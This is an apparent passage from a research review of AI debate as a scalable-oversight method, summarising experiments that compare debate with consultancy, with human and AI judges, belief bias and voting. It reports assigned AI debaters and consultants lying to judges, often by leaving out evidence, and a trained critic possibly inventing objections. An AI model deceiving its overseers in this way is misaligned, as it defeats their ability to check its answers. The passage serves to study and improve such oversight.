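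AI debate, however, resembles the laboratory quite closely, more than it resembles ordinary life. A judge is paid to read to the end and isn't friends with the debaters. The judge also gives a verdict immediately, so it hardly matters how long the persuasive effect lasts. The two settings differ more in subject matter, since many of these experiments measured opinions about policy, which can't be checked against a correct answer.

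People may also argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was a chatbot and others believed it was a person, but an AI wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to a chatbot argued less and were persuaded more. Many people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it.

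Deference to AI doesn't seem to be the main reason it persuades people about facts. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues reduced these beliefs even when participants thought the AI was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed despite being recognised as AI. People may defer to a chatbot on exercise but want a source with better credentials on medicine.

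If judges do argue back less, consultancy suffers more than debate, because a consultant's judge has to come up with the objections that an opponent would raise in a debate. But a passive judge could still accept whatever the more fluent debater says.

Experience with an unreliable adviser may not make people more careful if they never learn the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five reasoning questions with an AI that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. Liu, Salvi and colleagues did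 find that quiz takers gradually became more resistant to an AI's wrong answers, especially after catching it in an error they were sure about. But scalable oversight is for tasks where judges can't catch many errors themselves and nobody can give them the answers afterwards.

Nearly all of these experiments have a single persuader and no opponent, so they are direct evidence about consultancy but only indirect evidence about debate. The first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues comes closest to including an opponent. After GPT-4o had talked people into a conspiracy theory, the researchers revealed that it had misled them, and an AI rebutted its false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but a debate judge has to work out who is lying while both sides are still arguing. The participants in this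 experiment knew which AI to believe, and the one that had lied to them could not reply.

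## Does an opposing debater help a judge find the truth?

The first experiments to show judges two opposing arguments found no benefit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, and paid experienced writers to argue for one or the other. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, plus one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus when a judge picked their answer.

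The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to skim the story and choose an answer. They saw only the story on some questions, the story and both writers' quotations on others, and the story, quotations and arguments on the rest. The quotations made the judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

One possible reason was that neither writer had answered the other. So later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also kept only the better half of their 32 judges, gave them up to five minutes and let them abstain. With quotations alone, the judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With arguments and counter-arguments as well, they were right 72.2% and wrong 20.7%. The difference could be due to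 chance, and it mostly disappeared when judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure.

These experiments test debate more narrowly than their titles suggest. Judges could ignore the writers and search the story themselves, and the comparison groups also saw quotations the two sides had chosen. The results therefore show that the writers' own words didn't help judges who already had the writers' evidence.

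### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story, so the judges had to depend on the debaters. Judges were 84% accurate in debate and 74% accurate in consultancy, based on 154 debates and 96 consultancies among 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations so that judges knew they were genuine.

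Judges reported a probability for each answer and decided when to stop. Their score was

**log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) − 0.05*t***

where *p* is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who says 50% straight away scores −1, while one who is 95% sure of the wrong answer scores −4.3 or less. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Judges of consultancies would have scored higher by admitting ignorance at the start, even though they chose correctly 74% of the time. Most of the shortfall came from the penalty for extra rounds. But even without the penalty they would have scored no better than a coin toss, because confident mistakes are so costly.

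Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and they revealed 3.5% of the story against 5.8%. So judges did better with an opponent despite seeing less of the text. Lying consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, usually by leaving things out. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to extract key evidence from a lying consultant that an opponent would have had every reason to quote.

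Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and rarely engaged with its opponent's points. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who caught it in 87% of the consultancies in which it defended the wrong answer. Using skilled humans instead of GPT-4 thus seemed to make judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy.

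The result with humans is encouraging but not very secure. The difference between 84% and 74% only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.04), and the researchers started the consultancies months after they started the debates, with a somewhat different group of people. The stories were also fictional, so judges had no opinions to defend, whereas later experiments recruited judges who did.

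### More persuasive debaters

AI debaters first produced a clear benefit in 2024. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) again used questions about science fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. In each of three rounds, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 drafts of its argument, and a model that had not seen the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Debaters had 150 words per turn and consultants had 300, so the transcripts were equally long.

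| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model (GPT-4 Turbo) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges were no more or less accurate when they could question the debaters. This is surprising because Irving and Askell's informal trials had suggested that questions could be decisive.

Khan and colleagues also varied the debaters' skill. They held a tournament between 20 versions of four models and gave each version two Elo ratings, one for defending the correct answer and one for defending the wrong answer. The truth advantage, which is the first rating minus the second, was positive and was larger for the more persuasive models. When copies of the same model debated each other on new questions, judges were more accurate if the model was more persuasive. In consultancy, however, judges were less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive.

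The tournament's judges were language models, but some evidence suggests that the trend in debate also holds for people. Human judges were less accurate when the less persuasive Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 Turbo as debaters. However, they judged a different batch of questions, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the drop.

### Why an opponent changes the effect of skill

The toy model explains much of this pattern. Suppose the judge is neutral and the truth advantage is 1. A consultant's skill pushes the judge towards whichever answer the consultant defends, so the log-odds that the judge accepts that answer are skill + 1 if it is correct and skill − 1 if it is wrong. In a debate between copies of the same model, skill appears on both sides and cancels out.

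| Skill | Judge believes honest consultant | Judge believes lying consultant | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 73% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 55% | 73% |

As skill increases, lying consultants gain more than honest ones, because judges already believe most honest consultants, who therefore have little room to improve. Khan and colleagues observed the same pattern, but they suggest it arose because developers had already trained the models to argue well for correct answers, so optimisation mainly improved their deception. Both explanations may be true, but the table shows that consultancy would get worse even if extra skill helped honest and dishonest consultants equally.

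The model does not account for debate becoming more accurate. If the debaters' skills cancel out, accuracy should stay at 73%. It rises only if the truth advantage grows as debaters improve. For example, if the truth advantage increased by 0.25 with each step in skill, accuracy at the bottom of the table would be 85% with debate and 61% with consultancy.

A plausible reason for such growth in these experiments is that a long story usually contains better evidence for the correct answer than for the wrong one, but a weak debater may not find it. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations poorly. A more skilled debater would make fewer of these mistakes, but skill can't help a dishonest debater find evidence that isn't in the story. The growth should slow once honest debaters are already using the best evidence, so a trend among 2024 models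 may not continue indefinitely.

Other evidence for growth is weaker. Radhakrishnan, in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, found no strong relationship between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy when the two debaters were equally matched. But the debaters never saw each other's arguments, so a better debater could not expose a particular lie. Radhakrishnan did find that accuracy depended heavily on any difference in skill between the honest and dishonest debaters, as the model predicts.

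### What verified quotations contribute

Most of these successes depended on verified quotations. In Khan and colleagues' version, debaters put quotations between special tags, and a program searched for the same words in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones. Without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a new plot, and a judge who had never read the story would have no way to tell.

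The check shows that the words are in the story, but not that they support the debater's claim. One question used by Parrish and colleagues was about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some humans. The correct answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted real lines about the "masters" and argued that anyone who wants captives in good condition is probably a bounty hunter. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but no single quotation can prove that, so the judge has to rely on an opponent to point it out and then decide whether to believe the opponent.

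Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by removing them. Language model judges were least accurate when debaters could only argue, more accurate when they could argue and quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. So the debaters' own words helped the liar more than the honest debater. This agrees with the 2022 experiments, in which quotations helped and arguments did not. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% also said they relied mainly on quotations.

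Much of the benefit of debate in these experiments may therefore come from finding evidence. Two debaters with opposite goals search the story and together show the judge the passages that matter. That alone could help people supervise an AI system that has read a million documents. But it is different from helping a judge follow reasoning that would otherwise be too difficult, which the prime-counting game is supposed to illustrate.

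A judge who is given quotations still benefits from an opposing debater. In the 2023 experiment, consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did, but judges were less accurate with consultants because a lying consultant chose all the quotations they saw. Double consultancy, in which two consultants defend opposite answers without responding to each other, lets researchers separate the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of having them compete. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges reached more accurate verdicts with models trained to win debates than with models trained as consultants, even when each model gave only one speech and could not reply.

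### When the judge can see everything

If debate works mainly by revealing hidden evidence, it should help much less when the judge can already see all the evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets involved a text that the judge could not read. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic, science and the interpretation of images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

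Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every kind of task. But this comparison doesn't show that debate is worth using, since the judge might do just as well alone. When they couldn't see the text, three of the four judges were more accurate with debate than without help, though all of them did better still when they could read it. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, gained nothing from debate.

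On text questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the results depended on the judge. Gemma 7B was less accurate with debate than alone, as was Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. If they are right, debate had little or no benefit. Khan and colleagues had also found no benefit when GPT-4 debaters argued before Claude 2 on questions with no hidden text.

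Kenton and colleagues found that every debater they rated was more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, but this advantage didn't clearly grow with the debater's skill, whereas in Khan's tournament it did. More persuasive debaters made judges only slightly more accurate, mainly on questions about a text the judges couldn't see. Perhaps judges who can work out an answer themselves pay less attention to the debaters.

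These results are evidence against the claim that weaker judges benefit from any debate between stronger models. They are weaker evidence about what debate could achieve with better judges. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging debates was unfamiliar to the models, which developers had tuned to answer questions directly. All the models are also far less capable than those of 2026, so their accuracy is now mainly of historical interest.

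### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Debate beat consultancy in most of these experiments, but consultancy may be too weak a baseline, because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Fabien Roger argued in 2024 that researchers should instead compare debate with "open consultancy", in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. This is usually more effective than ordinary consultancy. Developers would still train the consultant to be as convincing as possible. If the truth is easier to argue for, this training should push even a dishonest model towards correct answers, without the complexity of a debate.

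Khan replied that this is a reasonable assumption about debate but not about consultancy. A capable model could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who isn't a mathematician might accept whichever one they read. In a debate the judge sees both arguments and must choose between them, and much of the benefit comes from that comparison.

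Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with "open debate", in which one debater chooses an answer and the other must oppose it. When free to choose, their model defended the correct answer on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images. A judge who always agreed with the model would therefore be right equally often. On the hidden-text questions, judges' overall accuracy was higher with open consultancy than with open debate. On the others, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both, and weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy.

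But overall accuracy can be misleading. Judges mostly agreed with the open consultant whether it was right or wrong. In open debate they accepted fewer correct answers but were much better at noticing wrong ones. As an invented example, suppose judges accept the AI's answer at the following rates.

| | Accepts correct answer | Accepts wrong answer | Accuracy if the AI is right 84% of the time | Difference in acceptance |
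|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 95% | 85% | 82% | 10 points |
| Open debate | 85% | 50% | 79% | 35 points |

In this example, someone who only wants an answer should choose open consultancy, unless the AI is right less than 78% of the time. A developer who is training the AI should choose open debate, because training works by rewarding some answers more than others, and the gap in reward between correct and wrong answers is much larger in debate here. A judge who accepts every answer is right 84% of the time, but the model learns nothing because correct and wrong answers get the same reward.

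For these comparisons, Kenton and colleagues reused existing conversations in which the assigned answer happened to match the one the model gave when asked directly. No model had to choose the answer that would be most convincing, so the experiment doesn't settle whether training would push an open consultant towards the truth, as Roger expects.

### Arguing against one's own answer

Assigning debaters their answers can also make debate look more effective than it is. Companies train their models to be honest, so a model assigned a false answer may defend it half-heartedly and be easy to beat. Khan and colleagues found that models sometimes conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. They chose reading questions partly because models conceded less often on them than in subjects like mathematics, where a convincing false proof is hard to write.

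Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using questions without a correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They treated a model's answer as its belief if it stayed the same when they reworded the question. Four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, debated the 145 questions that remained, with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. The debaters were more persuasive when they defended the answer they believed.

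But in a separate comparison of arguments that the same model had written for each side, GPT-5 rated the ones *against* the model's belief higher in quality, especially in clarity and relevance. The two AI judges apparently distinguished the better argument from the winning one, as did the raters who named a winner other than the debater they had scored higher. Another possible explanation is that the debate judge shared the debaters' moral views. Language models learn from similar text, so the judge may often have already favoured the side that a debater believed.

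If the effect is real, skill may not fully cancel out when a model debates a copy of itself. Both copies have the same beliefs, so the one defending the answer they believe is effectively the stronger debater. In most experiments the models probably knew the correct answer, so some of the measured truth advantage may be a belief advantage. When the model is mistaken, the copy defending the mistake would be more persuasive, and the judge would be more likely to endorse the error that debate is supposed to expose.

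Carro and colleagues also let models choose a side after reading a description of a judge whose opinions were designed to conflict with theirs. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. A debater that is free to choose its side may therefore still argue for an answer it doesn't believe, at least on questions where nobody can show that the judge is wrong.

### A critic who is free to agree

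*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies a version of debate in which neither debater is assigned an answer. A model called the proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, which is another copy of the model, reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution without a critic. The judge can see the whole problem in both cases.

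Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require a solver to infer a rule from example grids. Most solutions to some of these problems are correct, so a judge could get high accuracy on them by approving everything. They therefore used macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves them all has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41 out of 100.

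The table shows how much the critic improved macro-F1 for each pair of models. It also shows, based on a review of transcripts, how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
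| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (within chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (within chance) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs, by 7 to 16 points, and had no detectable effect on the other two. This is better evidence than the earlier comparisons with consultancy, because nobody had to defend an answer they would have rejected and no text was hidden from the judge. In the three pairs that debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions without rejecting many more of the correct ones. This kind of improvement is the most valuable for training, because a model rewarded for a wrong solution learns to produce similar ones.

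Debate's gain over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair halved with the simpler prompt because the judge did better in consultancy, not because it did worse in debate. The benefit doesn't seem to come just from having a second speaker, since using two independent consultants instead of one did not close the gap with debate on the programming problems.

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held for the three successful pairs. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, so it could add little. Those judges also checked solutions less often after hearing from a critic. For example, gpt-oss-20B checked the solution in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only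 31% with one. It tended to report that the critic disagreed without testing whether the objection was right.

A large difference in general ability is not enough to satisfy the first condition. The smaller Qwen debater solved 65% of the programming problems alone and its judge solved 52%, a gap of 13 points, yet debate didn't help. Debate did help the larger Qwen pair, where the gap was less than 9 points. It also wasn't enough for the debater to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, since this was true of all five pairs, including the smaller Qwen pair.

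Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. An irrelevant measure would still rank the three successful pairs highest one time in ten, and researchers who examine several possible explanations are likely to find one that fits. In every pair, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so we can't tell whether both are necessary. The successful pairs were also the most capable, so some other aspect of their ability might explain the results.

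Judges who saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's first response did as well as those who read the whole debate, including the rebuttals. In the successful pairs, they reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues had earlier found no significant difference between one round and three, and Khan and colleagues found that further rounds did not improve their strongest AI judge and made weaker ones worse. On problems like these, judges may need only a single independent criticism, which takes less work to produce than a debate.

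But it would be premature to abandon rebuttals. Elasky's critic had already read the proposer's solution, so its first response was a kind of rebuttal. Human judges in the 2023 experiment often made mistakes by stopping after one round, before the honest debater could answer a lie. Further rounds can help only if debaters use them to expose something new, and models not trained to debate may repeat themselves.

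The critics in this experiment also seem to have been largely sincere. When they were wrong, they usually approved a bad solution and seldom invented a flaw in a good one. In the successful pairs, the judges were about as reliable as their critics, with macro-F1 scores within 3 points of the critics' own. Training a critic to win could make it invent more objections, and a judge that learns so much from a sincere critic might be misled by a deceptive one.

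Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions before using debate to reward a model. This is easy for programming problems, because automatic tests show which solutions work. Scalable oversight is meant for tasks where developers can't check the answers this way, so they would have to test the conditions on easier questions and assume that the critic is still better than the judge on the hard ones.

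## Can debate correct judges who start out wrong?

The judges in many of these experiments answered questions about stories they hadn't read, so they had few prior beliefs about the answers. Real overseers may already believe the wrong answer, and belief bias could lead them to favour whichever debater agrees with them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked judges with existing views to assess claims about COVID-19. They screened 650 people and chose 68, half of whom held mainstream views on the disease and half of whom were sceptical of the scientific consensus.

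The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. A judge first said whether a claim was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then spent three rounds reading and questioning either two debaters or one consultant, and answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite sources that the researchers supplied. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

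| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Debate raised accuracy by 7 percentage points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues report that it helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 points compared with 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures are the gaps in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Mainstream judges appear to have gained more only because consultancy made them less accurate. The difference between 15.2 and 4.7 may also be due to chance, since it was not significant (*p* = 0.13) in a model that allowed for the same person judging several claims.

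The two groups also began with nearly the same accuracy, so the sceptics did not, on the whole, start out wrong. A judge's general attitude to COVID-19 is a poor guide to whether they are right about a particular claim. For example, one true claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viruses than surgical masks, and someone who distrusts masks may accept this more readily than someone who supports them. To find out whether debate corrects mistakes, we need to look at the judges who started out wrong about a particular claim.

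### Correcting mistakes and preserving correct answers

The published results are detailed enough to work out how often judges switched in each direction.

| Protocol | Wrong at first, then switched to the right answer | Right at first, then switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 45% | 15% |
| Consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Consultancy, when the consultant disputed the judge's first answer | 75% | 51% |

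Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting judges who started out wrong. It did better overall only because judges who were already right were half as likely to abandon their answer after a debate as after consultancy.

The last row helps explain this. When an honest consultant told mistaken judges that they were wrong, three quarters of them switched. In a debate, the honest side always disputes the judge's mistake, but the other side defends it, and fewer than half of the judges switched. Adding an opponent therefore made the honest speaker about 40% less successful. Debate was still better overall because an opponent made the liar about 70% less successful, but developers who hope it will correct mistaken judges should expect the opponent to defend those mistakes.

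Judges who were confidently wrong were the hardest to correct. In debates, 62% of mistaken judges switched if their initial confidence was below 40, 50% if it was between 40 and 70, and 33% if it was higher. Many of those who did not switch became more confident in their wrong answer. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, average confidence rose by about 10% with debate and 20% with consultancy.

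Debate did make judges' confidence more informative. A Brier score is the average squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Rahman and colleagues calculated a score of 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy, so judges who had heard a consultant would have scored better by always saying 50%.

### Vague beliefs about science

Many people had firm opinions about COVID-19 by the time of this study. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments instead used ten scientific and technological topics on which most people have only a vague impression, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. They analysed answers from 507 people, each of whom read only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could apply what they had learned in one to another.

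Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not developed aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers used this choice to balance the groups so that about half the judges in each had the correct general belief. Participants then chose between two more specific statements. In the aircraft example, the true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the country had funded exploratory research into such flights and concluded they weren't viable.

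Each debater then made three statements of up to 100 words. In one debate, the first debater pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. The second insisted that research had never produced a reliable supersonic aircraft, adding, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Judges had no verified quotations to settle the matter, so those who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which claim was more plausible.

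The table shows how many judges chose the correct specific statement before and after. In the last column, the question afterwards was about a different part of the same topic.

| Judge's general belief | Consultancy | Debate | Debate, then a related question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60.4% → 58.3% | 61.7% → 70.2% | 73.2% → 70.7% |
| Mistaken | 37.5% → 34.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 31.3% → 47.9% |
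| All | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% | 50.6% → 58.4% |

Debate produced a significant improvement (*p* = 0.028), and consultancy did not. But final accuracy was only 57.6%, and with 92 judges the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so we can't be sure that they did better than the 50% expected from guessing. Judges with the mistaken general belief improved most but were still wrong more often than right. This is the toy model's second case, in which a large gain still leaves verdicts that a developer shouldn't train on.

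The individual switches are better evidence that the debates favoured the truth. Nineteen of the judges who started out wrong (35%) switched to the right answer, while only four of those who started out right (11%) switched to the wrong one. With consultancy, the shares were 41% and 44%. As in the first study, having an opponent did not make mistaken judges more likely to change their minds, but it made correct judges much less likely to be misled. This result appeared in both studies despite their different topics, debaters and kinds of belief, although the second study is small.

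Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 in consultancy and from 58 to 68 in debate. After debates, more confident judges were more often right. In a larger sample that included people who would later discuss the debate in groups, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85, but only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold. A developer could discard the less confident verdicts and train on the rest, if the remaining questions were still the ones that needed oversight.

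Some of the judges counted as mistaken may have been partly right. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no domain experts verified them. One of their "true" statements is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, a claim whose truth depends heavily on what counts as an organ.

### Does the correction spread?

If a debate about one question also improved a judge's answers to others, developers could hold fewer debates. Carro and colleagues tested this by asking judges a different question at the end. A judge who had read the debate about American policy might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They could work out the answer if they had learned that Concorde carried passengers.

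After the debate, 58.4% answered the related question correctly, almost the same as the 57.6% who were right when the question didn't change. This evidence is too weak to support Carro and colleagues' interpretation that the benefit transfers. The result did not differ significantly from chance, and the true gap between the two kinds of question could plausibly be 13 to 15 points in either direction. The questions before and after the debate were also different, so one set may have been easier. Even a clear success would have shown transfer only between closely connected questions, because the researchers told the debaters to tie every argument to the general statement.

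Debate may also affect how people treat evidence without changing their conclusions. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment by Shi and colleagues (2024), who had a language model write debates between several characters about controversial issues. The debates shifted readers' beliefs no more than a conventional presentation of retrieved information did, but they had a buffering effect on people with a strong tendency towards bias. It is hard to call this a success or a failure of debate, because a reader who gives the other side a fairer hearing may still have good reasons to keep their view.

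### AI judges with borrowed beliefs

Developers will be tempted to use AI judges if human judges are expensive and biased. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on their human participants, including each person's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates about COVID-19 claims, these judges were right 77.3% of the time, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew the persona, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Without personas, GPT-4o scored 69.8% and a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 70.7%. Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges on claims about climate change, which these figures don't include.

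They suggest that judges with personas could help supervise frontier models. However, the judges with personas and the debaters were all GPT-4o, so the experiment did not test whether a persona helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. Nor did the personas make the model judge debates more like the people it was imitating. With a persona, it agreed with the corresponding person on 66.1% of the claims, and without one on 67.9%. If one judge is right 70.1% of the time and another 78.5%, they will agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims even if their mistakes are unrelated:

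**0.701 × 0.785 + 0.299 × 0.215 ≈ 0.61**

So the personas raised accuracy for some reason other than faithful imitation. We therefore can't use them to predict how a human sceptic would respond to a debate.

Carro and colleagues obtained much less favourable results. They tested AI judges without an assigned belief, and again after instructing them to hold either the correct or the mistaken general belief. The table shows accuracy before and after a debate, with asterisks marking significant changes.

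| AI judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief, half of them mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

The small open model Gemma-3-4B did worst. When it had no assigned belief, the debates lowered its accuracy from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what it would have gotten by guessing. Gemma was probably too weak to evaluate the arguments, while Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too similar to the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, to learn much from it. Carro and colleagues offer both explanations tentatively, since they did not directly vary the gap in ability between judge and debater.

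The stronger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, presumably from their training data, so a debate could add little. Instructing them to hold a mistaken belief left room for improvement, but they seldom improved. With the mistaken belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, rising from 3.5% to 20.2% accuracy, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.1% to 8.1%. Claude judges with the correct belief became slightly more accurate, so those with correct and mistaken beliefs moved further apart after reading the same debates, much as they would under biased assimilation.

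It is doubtful whether these models believed anything false. They were instructed to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false answer may just have been playing its assigned role. The results for people are therefore much better evidence about correcting prior beliefs. For developers who want to automate judging, the results without assigned beliefs are a more useful warning.

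### When a majority vote helps

A developer could also ask several judges and take a vote. If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

***p*²(3 − 2*p*)**

If three judges each have a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right 64.8% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. A very large panel of such judges would almost never be wrong.

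But voting makes verdicts worse on any question that fools most judges, and there may be many such questions even when judges average 60% accuracy. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on half of the questions, but only 30% of the time on the other half, which contain a trap such as a common misconception. A single judge is still right 60% of the time overall, but voting raises accuracy on the first half and lowers it on the second.

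| Number of judges | All questions equally hard | Half the questions contain a trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 59% |
| 5 | 68% | 58% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 50% |

A developer who measured only the average accuracy of individual judges could not tell which column applied.

When one AI model supplies all the votes, their errors overlap heavily. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models repeatedly choose the better of two responses to a prompt. On a deliberately difficult set of 419 examples, the smallest model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the correlation between one vote's errors and another's was 0.94 to 0.97 for models in its family and 0.66 to 0.71 for models in another.

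Yang and colleagues predicted the accuracy of these panels to within two percentage points with a formula that includes the correlation between judges' errors. If the correlation is 0.7 and each judge is right 60% of the time, the formula gives a panel of three an accuracy of 60.3%. That is 0.3 points better than a single judge, compared with 4.8 points if the errors were independent. Panels that mixed different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors. These judges were rating responses instead of debates, but there is no obvious reason why the errors of copies of a model would be less correlated when they judge debates.

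### Voting and discussion in practice

To estimate how accurate human judges would be if they voted, Carro and colleagues sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority answer was correct in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The 65.3% is the highest accuracy that human judges reached under any protocol, and it is clearly above chance.

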